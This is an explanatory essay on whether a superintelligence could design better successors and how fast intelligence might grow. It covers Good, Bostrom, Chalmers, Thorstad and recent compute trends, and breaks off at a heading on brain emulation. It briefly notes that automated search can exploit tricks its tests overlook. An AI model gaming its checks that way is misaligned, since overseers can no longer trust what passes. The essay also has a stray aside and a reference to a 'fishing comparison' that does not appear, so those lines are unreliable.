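# Whether a superintelligence could design its successor more easily than humans could, and what follows for the speed of intelligence growth

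## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Under stricter definitions, it must also outperform large human organisations. AI companies today build increasingly capable models, mostly by training them. Engineers set up a program with billions of adjustable numbers, run it over a great deal of data, and keep the result if it performs well. They specify very little about how the system should think. Companies also give their existing models a growing share of the work, and some researchers expect AI systems to take over the design of their successors entirely.

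Whether a superintelligence could design its successor more easily than humans could depends on whether a more capable mind is also better at designing minds, and whether each successive mind is harder to design. Even if a more capable mind is a better designer, the speed of progress remains uncertain, because its job may also be harder. Other fields give some reason to worry about this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour just to keep progress at the same rate.

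### Good's inference

The idea is nearly as old as electronic computing. In 1951, Alan Turing thought it probable that machine thinking, once begun, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in the timeline in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described a specific mechanism in 1959 and gave it its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*).

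Good's argument is nearly true by definition up to the word "therefore". He defines the machine as better than any human at every intellectual activity, and design is one of those activities, so the machine is better than any human at design. An explosion also requires the process to repeat. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit this unstated step, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, each better at AI research than its maker. The steps must also be large enough and quick enough. If a machine took ten years to design a successor one per cent better than itself, Good's inference would hold, but the result would not be an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's word "unquestionably" because an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder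 to find or if some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. The philosopher David Chalmers has set out premises that would fill this gap, mainly that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Good also thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his inference doesn't depend on the date.

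### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), proposed a simple way of keeping the designer and the job apart. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as an equation:

dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate at which a system's intelligence grows. O is what Bostrom calls optimization power, the design effort that goes into improving the system, whether from humans or the system itself. R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement.

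In an invented example, ten units of design effort against a resistance of one raise a system's capability by ten points a year. Each new system provides twice the effort of the one before. The table shows the yearly gain under three assumptions about resistance.

| Design effort | Gain if resistance stays put | Gain if resistance doubles each time | Gain if resistance triples each time |
|---|---|---|---|
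| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 80 | 80 | 10 | 3.0 |

In every column, the designer in the bottom row is eight times as effective as the one in the top row. Yet depending on the column, progress is eight times as fast, unchanged, or less than a third as fast. Even in the middle column, where progress stays at ten points a year, growth slows in percentage terms because the total keeps rising.

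Benthall works out the continuous version, in which effort rises linearly with the system's own intelligence, plus a constant for outside help. If resistance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also rises linearly with intelligence, the two increases eventually cancel, and the yearly gain in intelligence approaches a fixed amount. As a reason to expect the second case, he suggests that a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each further one, but he concedes that this is not decisive against an explosion.

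Any prediction from the ratio depends entirely on what one claims about effort and resistance. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, calls the equation "true by definition", and Benthall complains that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. Bostrom expected resistance to hold steady or fall once machines reached roughly human level, and effort to rise as success attracted money and attention. He concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't rule out decades.

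Part of his case for low resistance was that a human-level machine could become much smarter by quickly reading everything on the internet. A commenter in the reading group found it odd that such a machine would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The development of language models has supported that objection. Developers trained them on internet text from the start, long before anyone could call the models human-level, so much of the gain from reading the internet came early.

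Bostrom also gave the name "crossover" to the point at which a system's own actions become the main source of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would. If Google's products handled nearly everything its employees did, a 10% gain across all of them would speed the company up by close to 10%, and the feedback loop would begin to matter.

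### The design cycle

A design cycle is one round of making a successor. Someone proposes a change, builds a system that includes it, checks the result, and puts the new system to work on the next round.

For a present-day language model, the round goes roughly as follows. Researchers think of a change to the training code or the data and try it on small models. If it works, engineers write it into the code for a full-size model, gather and clean the data, and start a training run, in which many chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Such a run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The model then gets further training. In mathematics and programming, for instance, it makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check identifies the successful ones, and the model learns from the difference between the successes and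 the failures. Staff test the finished system for ability and unwanted behaviour, then release it to customers and to their own research teams, where it helps with the next change.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a whole research arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. Improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next, but no program has to edit itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses the "self" in "self-improvement" to mean that the process builds on its own results, which does not require a single self to persist throughout.

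Good had a different kind of design in mind. He held that to design an ultraintelligent machine "one needs to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". Training has let engineers avoid much of that requirement, because they can produce a capable model without knowing how it works. Direct design, in which the designer understands how a mind works and specifies it, has so far played a small part, but that could change. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, allows that future systems might plan and program their improvements directly, or improve their own hardware, in ways that look little like today's AI research. A superintelligence might therefore design its successor by a different process from the one humans use, as well as a faster one.

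Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip around the loop takes. It varies greatly depending on what is being improved. Chan and colleagues observe that developers can use better software in their research almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

### Compute and efficiency

Compute is computation treated as a resource, and AI developers use it in three main ways. Training compute is used to produce models, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, whether they are answering customers or doing research. A finding about one kind need not hold for another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the inference compute that would run automated researchers, so he warns that his results leave open whether a shortage of training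 or experimental compute could prevent an intelligence explosion.

Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in methods. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles efficiency. One simple benchmark is how well OpenAI's GPT-2 predicted text in 2019. By their figures, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. They add that a fuller account would also consider practical abilities and whether the gains depend on model size.

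The distinction between efficiency and intelligence matters for what a superintelligence would contribute. Tadepalli defines efficiency as research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability as the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Higher efficiency is like having more researchers, while higher capability is like having researchers who can do things the old ones could not. Older economic models of research combine everyone's labour into a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds that implausible.

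Ord similarly objects that several recent models of an intelligence explosion track only computational efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour. No one has yet modelled the explosion in intelligence itself, but he thinks the existing models may still be useful as a lower bound, because an AI that can make itself run on less compute could also choose to make itself smarter.

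### Four claims that often pass for one

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it, whether the gains taper off or keep accelerating. Others reserve the phrase for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Because its meaning varies, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase and define narrower terms, which make it possible to distinguish four claims.

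The weakest claim is that AI helps AI research. This is a feedback loop, meaning that a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies have one. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software. AI has long had such loops, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that evidence of AI's growing part in research does not by itself show that the process can keep itself going.

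A stronger claim is that AI can do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues use "automatability" to mean that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people at that point, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. Whether improvements in algorithmic efficiency can sustain it depends on how much the yearly amount of new improvement rises when efficiency doubles and outside inputs stay fixed. If yearly improvement less than doubles, the growth rate falls and progress tapers off. If it exactly doubles, growth is exponential at a constant rate. Progress accelerates only if yearly improvement more than doubles.

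Full automation does not guarantee that result. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold at the point where a gain in research ability raises productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress, which does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. Full automation is not necessary either. In Tadepalli's model, some research tasks always remain for humans, yet progress can accelerate without limit if the human share shrinks fast enough and efficiency grows fast enough.

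The strongest claim is that capability explodes, but definitions of an intelligence explosion differ. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* gave its interviewees a third definition, in which AI builds more advanced AI, which does the same again faster and better, resulting in exponential growth. Constant exponential growth would satisfy the last part of this third definition, but it would not count as acceleration under Cunningham and colleagues' test.

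An explosion as Chan and colleagues define it also differs from self-sustaining acceleration, since either can occur without the other. If automation made AI research ten times as fast, once, and the pace then held steady, five years of advances would fit into six months. That would meet their definition, but the acceleration would have stopped after a single jump. If instead the pace of progress rose by one per cent a year with no outside help, the acceleration would be self-sustaining but too slow to meet their definition, because the pace would take about seventy years to double.

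In the simplest models, any self-sustaining acceleration reaches infinity at a finite date, so the third and fourth claims coincide. Ord shows that this depends on the form of the equations. Other equally simple equations give growth that is faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity at any finite date. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, since growth would presumably hit some limit first. A model that goes to infinity can still describe growth correctly for a while, and if the limit is many orders of magnitude above present systems, that period could be short and still cover an enormous range of capability.

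## The argument that a better designer can always design something better

Good's inference covers only one round of design. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, extends it to a whole series of machines, and states the premises separately so that a critic has to say which one fails. He distinguishes three levels. "AI", in his usage, means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his label for superintelligence, means one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

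1. Humans will build AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and every line holds only "absent defeaters". He gives two arguments for the first line. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it faster.

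A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a law against building AI+, and a machine with no motivation to build a successor. Chalmers thought that lack of motivation and deliberate prevention were the most likely defeaters. He did not define a defeater as anything that prevents superintelligence, because that would have made his conclusion trivially true. But as the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) points out, the probability of AI++ still depends on the probability of defeaters.

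It can also be unclear whether an obstacle is a defeater or shows that a premise is false. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as bad luck that stops a capable designer or as a sign that the designer was never capable. If a shortage of computer chips counts as bad luck, the argument could be sound and superintelligence might still never arrive.

### Getting past the human level

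The step from AI to AI+ depends on the first AI being produced by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If it is, then by definition someone can soon improve the method and produce a more intelligent system. The only doubt is therefore whether the method will be extendible.

Biological reproduction has made every human-level intelligence so far, but it isn't obviously extendible, because parents don't get cleverer children by becoming better at reproducing. Brain simulation has a similar problem, since a more faithful copy is still a copy of the same brain. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. He added that a method that isn't extendible might still help, if simulated researchers running on fast hardware found one that is.

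A method could be "easily improved" without ever improving enough to produce AI+. AI begins at the level of an average person and AI+ begins above the most intelligent person, so the improvement could stop somewhere in between. Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are at or near a maximum of intelligence, or that the human ability to create intelligence happens to reach its limit at about the human level. He finds neither very plausible, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit.

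The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his argument requires only a small, finite extension to get from AI to AI+, after which he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. In a survey the same year, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave reasons to think the first extension would be easy: software can run on more hardware, communicate faster internally, copy itself and have its code edited, none of which a brain can readily do.

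That seems a good answer to McDermott on the step just past human level. But it makes the argument depend more on the step from AI+ to AI++, because each new machine then has to discover a method that nobody can describe in advance.

### The proportionality thesis

For that step Chalmers uses mathematical induction, a form of proof that shows that a series starts and that each member leads to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ machine, AI₀ its creator, and δ the gap in intelligence between them. Each later machine is created by the one before it and exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ. If every machine produces the next, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence, including AI++.

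Most of this argument is true by definition. Its substantive claim is that a machine significantly more intelligent than its maker can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker could. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, because it requires design ability to rise at least in proportion to intelligence.

Suppose humans have an intelligence of 100 and the best machine they can build has 110. That machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its designers, so under the thesis it can build a machine at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best one humans can build. The new machine would have an intelligence of at least 121, the next at least 133, and so on.

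The starting point matters as much as the proportion. If humans at 100 could build nothing better than 95, then by the same rule that machine could build nothing better than about 90, and each successor would be less capable than the last. Chalmers must therefore also assume that humans are already at a "takeoff point", able to build something more capable than themselves. He thinks we probably are, at least for abilities such as programming.

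Chalmers's argument requires the thesis to hold for only one type of system, one that can keep producing better systems of the same type until it reaches superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, gains of 10% each time would reach it in 49 generations.

A claim of 10% gains depends on a scale, and Chalmers admits that the choice of scale can determine whether the argument succeeds. Replacing each number in the series 100, 110, 121 with its logarithm turns the two 10% gains into gains of 2.07% and 2.03%, and later gains continue to shrink, even though the machines are the same. Chalmers therefore allows only scales that fit people's ordinary sense of what "far more intelligent" means. This restriction is reasonable but loose, so nobody can test the thesis precisely until someone supplies a measure.

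Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires some ability that a system can use to create another system with more of that ability. His example is programming, since a machine that programs better than its makers can write one that programs better still. Improving that ability must also improve others that people care about. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. A machine that programs brilliantly might be no wiser than its makers, though it might be able to create a system that was.

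### When the gains shrink

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% improvement might lead to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, because 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 and all the later factors multiply to only about 1.21.

McDermott argued that the proof is flawed because of the same possibility, that ever smaller increases could reach a limit. Chalmers replies that his definitions rule this out, since each machine must exceed the last by at least δ. He is right about the logic, but he gives no reason to think real machines would satisfy the definitions.

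How much this matters depends on how fast the gains shrink. In every row of the table, the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers. The rows differ in how much of each percentage gain carries over to the next generation. The entries are multiples of the human designers' intelligence.

| Share of each gain that carries over | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Final level |
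|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.59 | 117 | no limit |
| 99% | 2.49 | 45 | about 17,300 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Strictly speaking, the proportionality thesis is false in every row but the top one. Yet when 99% of each percentage gain carries over to the next, the series still passes a hundred times human intelligence, after 65 generations instead of 49. Showing that returns diminish somewhat therefore doesn't show that superintelligence is out of reach. When only 90% carries over, the series stalls before it reaches three times the human level. A bigger first jump doesn't prevent stalling if the gains shrink quickly. If the first machine were twice as intelligent as its human designers but each later percentage gain were half the one before, the limit would be about 4.8 times the human level.

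Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, approaches the same issue by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons, and the reaction grows only if k is above one. He asks what the equivalent number is for "cognitive reinvestment", in which a system uses its thinking to improve its own thinking.

Yudkowsky gives the pessimistic answer, though he doesn't hold it himself. On many problems in computer science, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computation, so the return grows only as the logarithm of the work put in. With base-10 logarithms, a system that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gets back 3. If it adds those 3 to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets back 3.001. The system has improved, but this has added almost nothing to its ability to improve further.

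Chalmers expected the opposite, that a designer 10% better than its predecessor would make breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. It could also notice a promising kind of mind quite different from existing designs and build it directly, which he calls "hill-leaping", whereas a designer limited to small adjustments can reach a design that no further small adjustment improves.

If the gains do fade, he falls back on speed. A system that did in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in five years would be far more capable than any human organisation, even if it had only thoughts that a human could have.

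### What brains and researchers show

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence that gains in intelligence do not become steeply harder to achieve is human evolution. If each comparable gain took ten times as much work as the last, natural selection should have taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Yudkowsky calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified", but says that a more careful analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

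The evidence from human evolution may help us estimate how quickly brains became harder to improve, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, but it can't show whether a more intelligent designer does the job better. Natural selection did not become a cleverer designer as brains improved, and *Homo erectus* did not design its descendants' brains. The evidence also stops at present-day humans.

Chalmers's argument from evolution is also weakened by a selection effect, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in response. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, any species able to study the question will find that it evolved in its own history. An easy-looking path from ape to human is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Chalmers accepts that this casts some doubt on the argument, but he agrees with them that selection effects don't undermine the evidence from intelligence evolving separately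 in other animals, such as octopuses.

Yudkowsky also argues from human history. Agriculture, science and computers all helped people make later discoveries, but people could never use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he concludes that its growth should be much steeper than the roughly exponential growth of the world economy. This difference is real, and a good reason not to treat past economic growth as a ceiling. But how much steeper the growth would be depends on how much a better brain helps in designing the next one, which the proportionality thesis was supposed to specify.

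Chalmers's own evidence comes from differences among people. He suggests that Alan Turing's design abilities differed only somewhat from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections to Chalmers's Turing example. The first is that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. At most it shows that proportionality held then, but the argument works only if proportionality holds through many rounds of improvement. The second is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, and they did not design computers. If we compare only design ability, it's no longer obvious that Turing's advantage was small, or that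 his machines had any design ability to compare.

Both objections seem right to me as readings of the example, one might say, but they leave something standing.

Researchers with similar brains and schooling can differ enormously in output. But people have never designed their own successors, so these differences do not show that a researcher's advantage passes on to what they design.

Teaching is perhaps the closest thing to a test of Good's argument in humans. Chalmers recounts how a teacher at one of his talks adapted the argument to teaching. A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher, and teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could train still better ones, in an unending "teaching explosion". Nobody has seen such an explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits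 of the brain would eventually flatten the gains anyway. The comparison doesn't refute Good, because a designer of machines doesn't have to work within a fixed brain, but it does show that an argument worded like his can fit a process that never leads to an explosion.

### The civilisation behind the first machine

Chalmers's induction treats the creator of the first AI+ as a single mind, which the machine surpasses by definition. But companies build AI systems, using thousands of staff, specialised chips, published research and software that other people wrote. A machine could be more intelligent than any individual and still be a worse designer than a company with these resources. The gap δ between the machine and its creator would then be zero or negative, and the series would not start.

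Yudkowsky describes a related view, which he tentatively attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, that any one AI would be insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people. The world's research would therefore drive AI progress for some time, and each AI's work on itself would add little. If ten thousand equally good researchers work on AI, a machine that does the work of two of them adds only 0.02% to the effort.

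One reply is that the machine can speed up progress by adding to civilisation's work, using the same papers and tools, without having to compete with it. A single machine would add very little, so the reply depends on making many copies. *From AGI to ASI* considers a hypothetical in which recent growth in spending, hardware and algorithms continues for ten years. The computing resources that run one AI system today would then be able to run more copies than there are people. The report also notes that more advanced systems may each need much more computation.

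People disagree about whether copies of one researcher would contribute as much as the same number of different researchers. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, defends the possibility of rapid growth. In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini imagined duplicating a talented researcher called Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and branch out, whereas a company hiring that many extra people would have to accept less and less able candidates. A commenter agreed that a few Avas would be useful, but predicted that a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots, and argued that science relies on disagreement between different people. This objection is strongest when the work requires a new idea, and weaker when it involves running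 thousands of separate experiments.

Another way to answer the objection is to adopt the stricter definition of superintelligence used in *From AGI to ASI*, which requires a system to outperform large organisations. Such a system would clearly be a better designer than the company that built it, so the induction would have its first step. But this definition makes superintelligence harder to reach, and Chalmers's argument cannot explain how machines get from outperforming a person to outperforming a company.

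The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in 2017 that intelligence depends on its environment. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings may not be much more capable. Chalmers answered similar objections from several commentators, who thought that AI would lack a body or a culture. He replied that developers can supply these by giving a system a robotic body and other intelligent systems to live among, or by simulating the surroundings along with the brain.

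That shows that a machine could have the kind of intelligence that grows out of an environment, but it doesn't settle whether the gains would continue. They could shrink, for example, if the environment improves more slowly than the mind, because each better mind would then get less out of it. The series would keep going only if the machines also became better at making tools, problems and training material for their successors.

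### Thorstad's case and the answers to it

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his argument largely depended on it. Thorstad's paper does concentrate on it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

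Thorstad starts from the premise that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs unusually strong evidence. Fast growth in the past is not enough, because fast growth often ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion.

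He then gives reasons to expect AI progress to slow down too. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and a better researcher still faces the harder ones that remain. A single process that is hard to speed up can hold back the rest, and physical limits eventually restrict every process.

The fishing comparison does not by itself show how fast intelligence would grow. Thorstad defines falling research productivity as a smaller result from the same research effort, but self-improving machines would supply a growing amount of effort. The speed of growth therefore depends on Bostrom's ratio of effort to resistance.

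Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computation brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

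The transistor example is persuasive against anyone who equates intelligence with hardware. The chess and Go results are harder to interpret because players' strength is measured in Elo points. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is linear in points but exponential in odds. This is the same difficulty with logarithms that arose for Chalmers, but here it weakens the case against him.

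Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond to critics such as Thorstad by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it, faces weaker objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

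Thorstad was arguing against sustained growth over several orders of magnitude, so these answers leave much of his argument intact, but they limit what follows from it. A series of machines that stalled at 2.65 times human intelligence would fall far short of Chalmers's AI++, but people would still have to deal with systems well beyond the most intelligent humans. *From AGI to ASI* agrees with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, is a strong assumption. It expects frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before that date, but adds that nobody knows at what level of capability growth would slow.

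## Human-led ways to greater intelligence and how far each extends

Chalmers's argument requires at least one method of making intelligence, and the method must be one its users can keep improving. People have tried or proposed five main methods: writing the intelligence as a program, training a large network, making candidate programs compete, copying a brain, and changing human biology. These differ in how much the designer has to understand and in how long one generation takes, which ranges from seconds to decades.

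### Hand-written programs

In the early decades of AI, many researchers tried to design intelligence directly by writing down how a machine should think. To build an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s, engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules, such as which bacteria to suspect given certain symptoms and test results. The most ambitious such project was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His staff tried to enter common sense by hand and over the years wrote millions of statements about everyday things.

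A programmer can add a rule in an afternoon, so a generation can be very short. But rules interact, and the work of keeping them consistent grows faster than their number. A thousand rules form about 500,000 pairs that might conflict, and ten thousand form about 50 million. Specialists also know much that they can't state. Anyone can recognise a cat, but nobody has written a reliable rule for recognising one in a photograph. Expert systems were useful in narrow fields but failed on cases their developers had not foreseen. Cyc had some commercial uses but never came close to general intelligence.

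Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found a recurring pattern in the history of AI. Researchers built their own knowledge into a system, which improved for a while and then plateaued, and eventually a method that relied on large amounts of computation overtook it. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

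Sutton's main explanation is that researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, computing becomes far cheaper. Programs that search or learn get better on faster computers, while lists of rules do not. He also thinks that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should therefore build only the methods for discovering that complexity.

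These are selected examples, and two of them are board games with exact rules and a clear winner. *From AGI to ASI*, by Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also qualifies the lesson by pointing out that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess. It attributes breakthroughs to more efficient search, such as learning to estimate which positions are promising. People still had to invent those techniques, so human insight has remained important, but it now goes into designing how systems learn more than into supplying them with knowledge.

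Sutton's evidence is also about human designers, so it leaves open whether a much more capable machine could make direct design work.

### Training large networks

To train a network, people specify how its adjustable numbers combine, what data it learns from, how to measure its errors, and how to correct them. For a language model, the error is the gap between its prediction of the next piece of a text and what comes next. The training program uses calculus to work out, for each number, whether a slight increase would have made the error larger or smaller, then changes every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

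This procedure works without anyone understanding the result, because it needs only an error that a computer can measure and a network flexible enough to reduce it. Predicting text well requires grammar, many facts and some reasoning, so a network that gets better at prediction acquires some of each. But engineers who want to improve one ability can't look up which numbers to change.

Training has also been unusually predictable. Performance tends to follow approximate power laws as developers increase model size, data and compute, so a company can estimate how much better a larger model will be before paying to train it. But under a power law, each improvement of the same proportion requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If every tenfold increase in compute removed a tenth of the remaining prediction error, for example, halving the error would take nearly four million times as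 much compute.

Developers have been able to afford such increases because three things have grown at once. *From AGI to ASI* gives these yearly rates:

- Hardware improvements multiply the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5, a trend that goes back six decades.
- Companies multiply their spending on hardware by about 2.5, a rate they have kept up for roughly ten years.
- Better algorithms multiply what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute by about 3.

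Together these make 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to about 10. They call the combined quantity effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for better methods.

They stress that each factor is uncertain, though perhaps hardware least, and that the errors multiply too. One newer estimate puts algorithmic progress at about 6 times a year, which would raise total growth to 22.5 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues found a slower rate of about 2.5 for matching GPT-2, which would lower the total to 9.4. Over five years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 100,000 at 10 times a year, and by a factor of almost six million at 22.5.

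Spending is the factor least likely to keep growing. A company that spent $1 billion this year and multiplied its budget by 2.5 every year would be spending about $9.5 trillion annually in ten years. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends held, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take eighteen months instead of about a year. This estimate may be optimistic, because researchers need hardware to test new algorithms, so flat spending might also slow algorithmic progress.

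The rate at which capability grows with effective compute is unknown. *From AGI to ASI* says that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in the best systems' capability. It also cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Developers already rely on other material too. Over the last year, the later stages of training, in which a model practises on scored tasks, have started to use as much compute as the text-prediction stage, or more, so people now have to specify good tasks and reliable scoring as well as collect data.

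A full-size training run takes three months or more, and a generation takes longer because research comes before the run and testing after it. Genewein and colleagues also report fairly broad agreement among researchers that the current approach won't reach human-level general intelligence without abilities it now lacks, such as learning continually after release. Training is extendible in Chalmers's sense, since developers have extended it many times, but how much further they can extend it without a new idea is unknown.

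### Evolutionary search

Engineers can also imitate evolution. They specify a way to vary candidate programs and a test that scores them. A computer then generates variants, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and repeats the process with those.

Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, combine this with training. A language model proposes changes to a program, which are much better informed than random mutations, and an automatic test scores the results. *From AGI to ASI* credits this approach with new mathematical constructions, faster ways to multiply matrices (the main calculation inside neural networks) and improved circuits for production chips. Some of these discoveries can make AI cheaper to build or run, but people still chose the problems and wrote the tests.

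Each generation of an evolutionary search takes as long as testing its candidates. A short program may take seconds to test, but a full-size AI model has to be trained first. A search with 50 generations of 100 candidates would need 5,000 training runs. If each run took three months, the search would last more than twelve years, even if a company trained all the candidates in each generation at the same time. Researchers therefore usually evolve components or small models, and then have to check that the improvements carry over to large models.

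Evolutionary search also gets less information from each attempt than training does. Its score for a candidate doesn't show how to improve that candidate, whereas training uses calculus to find which way to adjust each number in the network. Evolution is therefore a poor way to set billions of numbers, but it is more useful for things that calculus can't easily adjust, such as the text of a program.

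In principle, the method can keep working as long as the search can reach better candidates and a test can identify them. The test is the harder requirement, because a search keeps whatever scores well, including tricks the test's designers overlooked, and nobody yet has a fast, reliable test of general intelligence above the human level.

### Brain emulation

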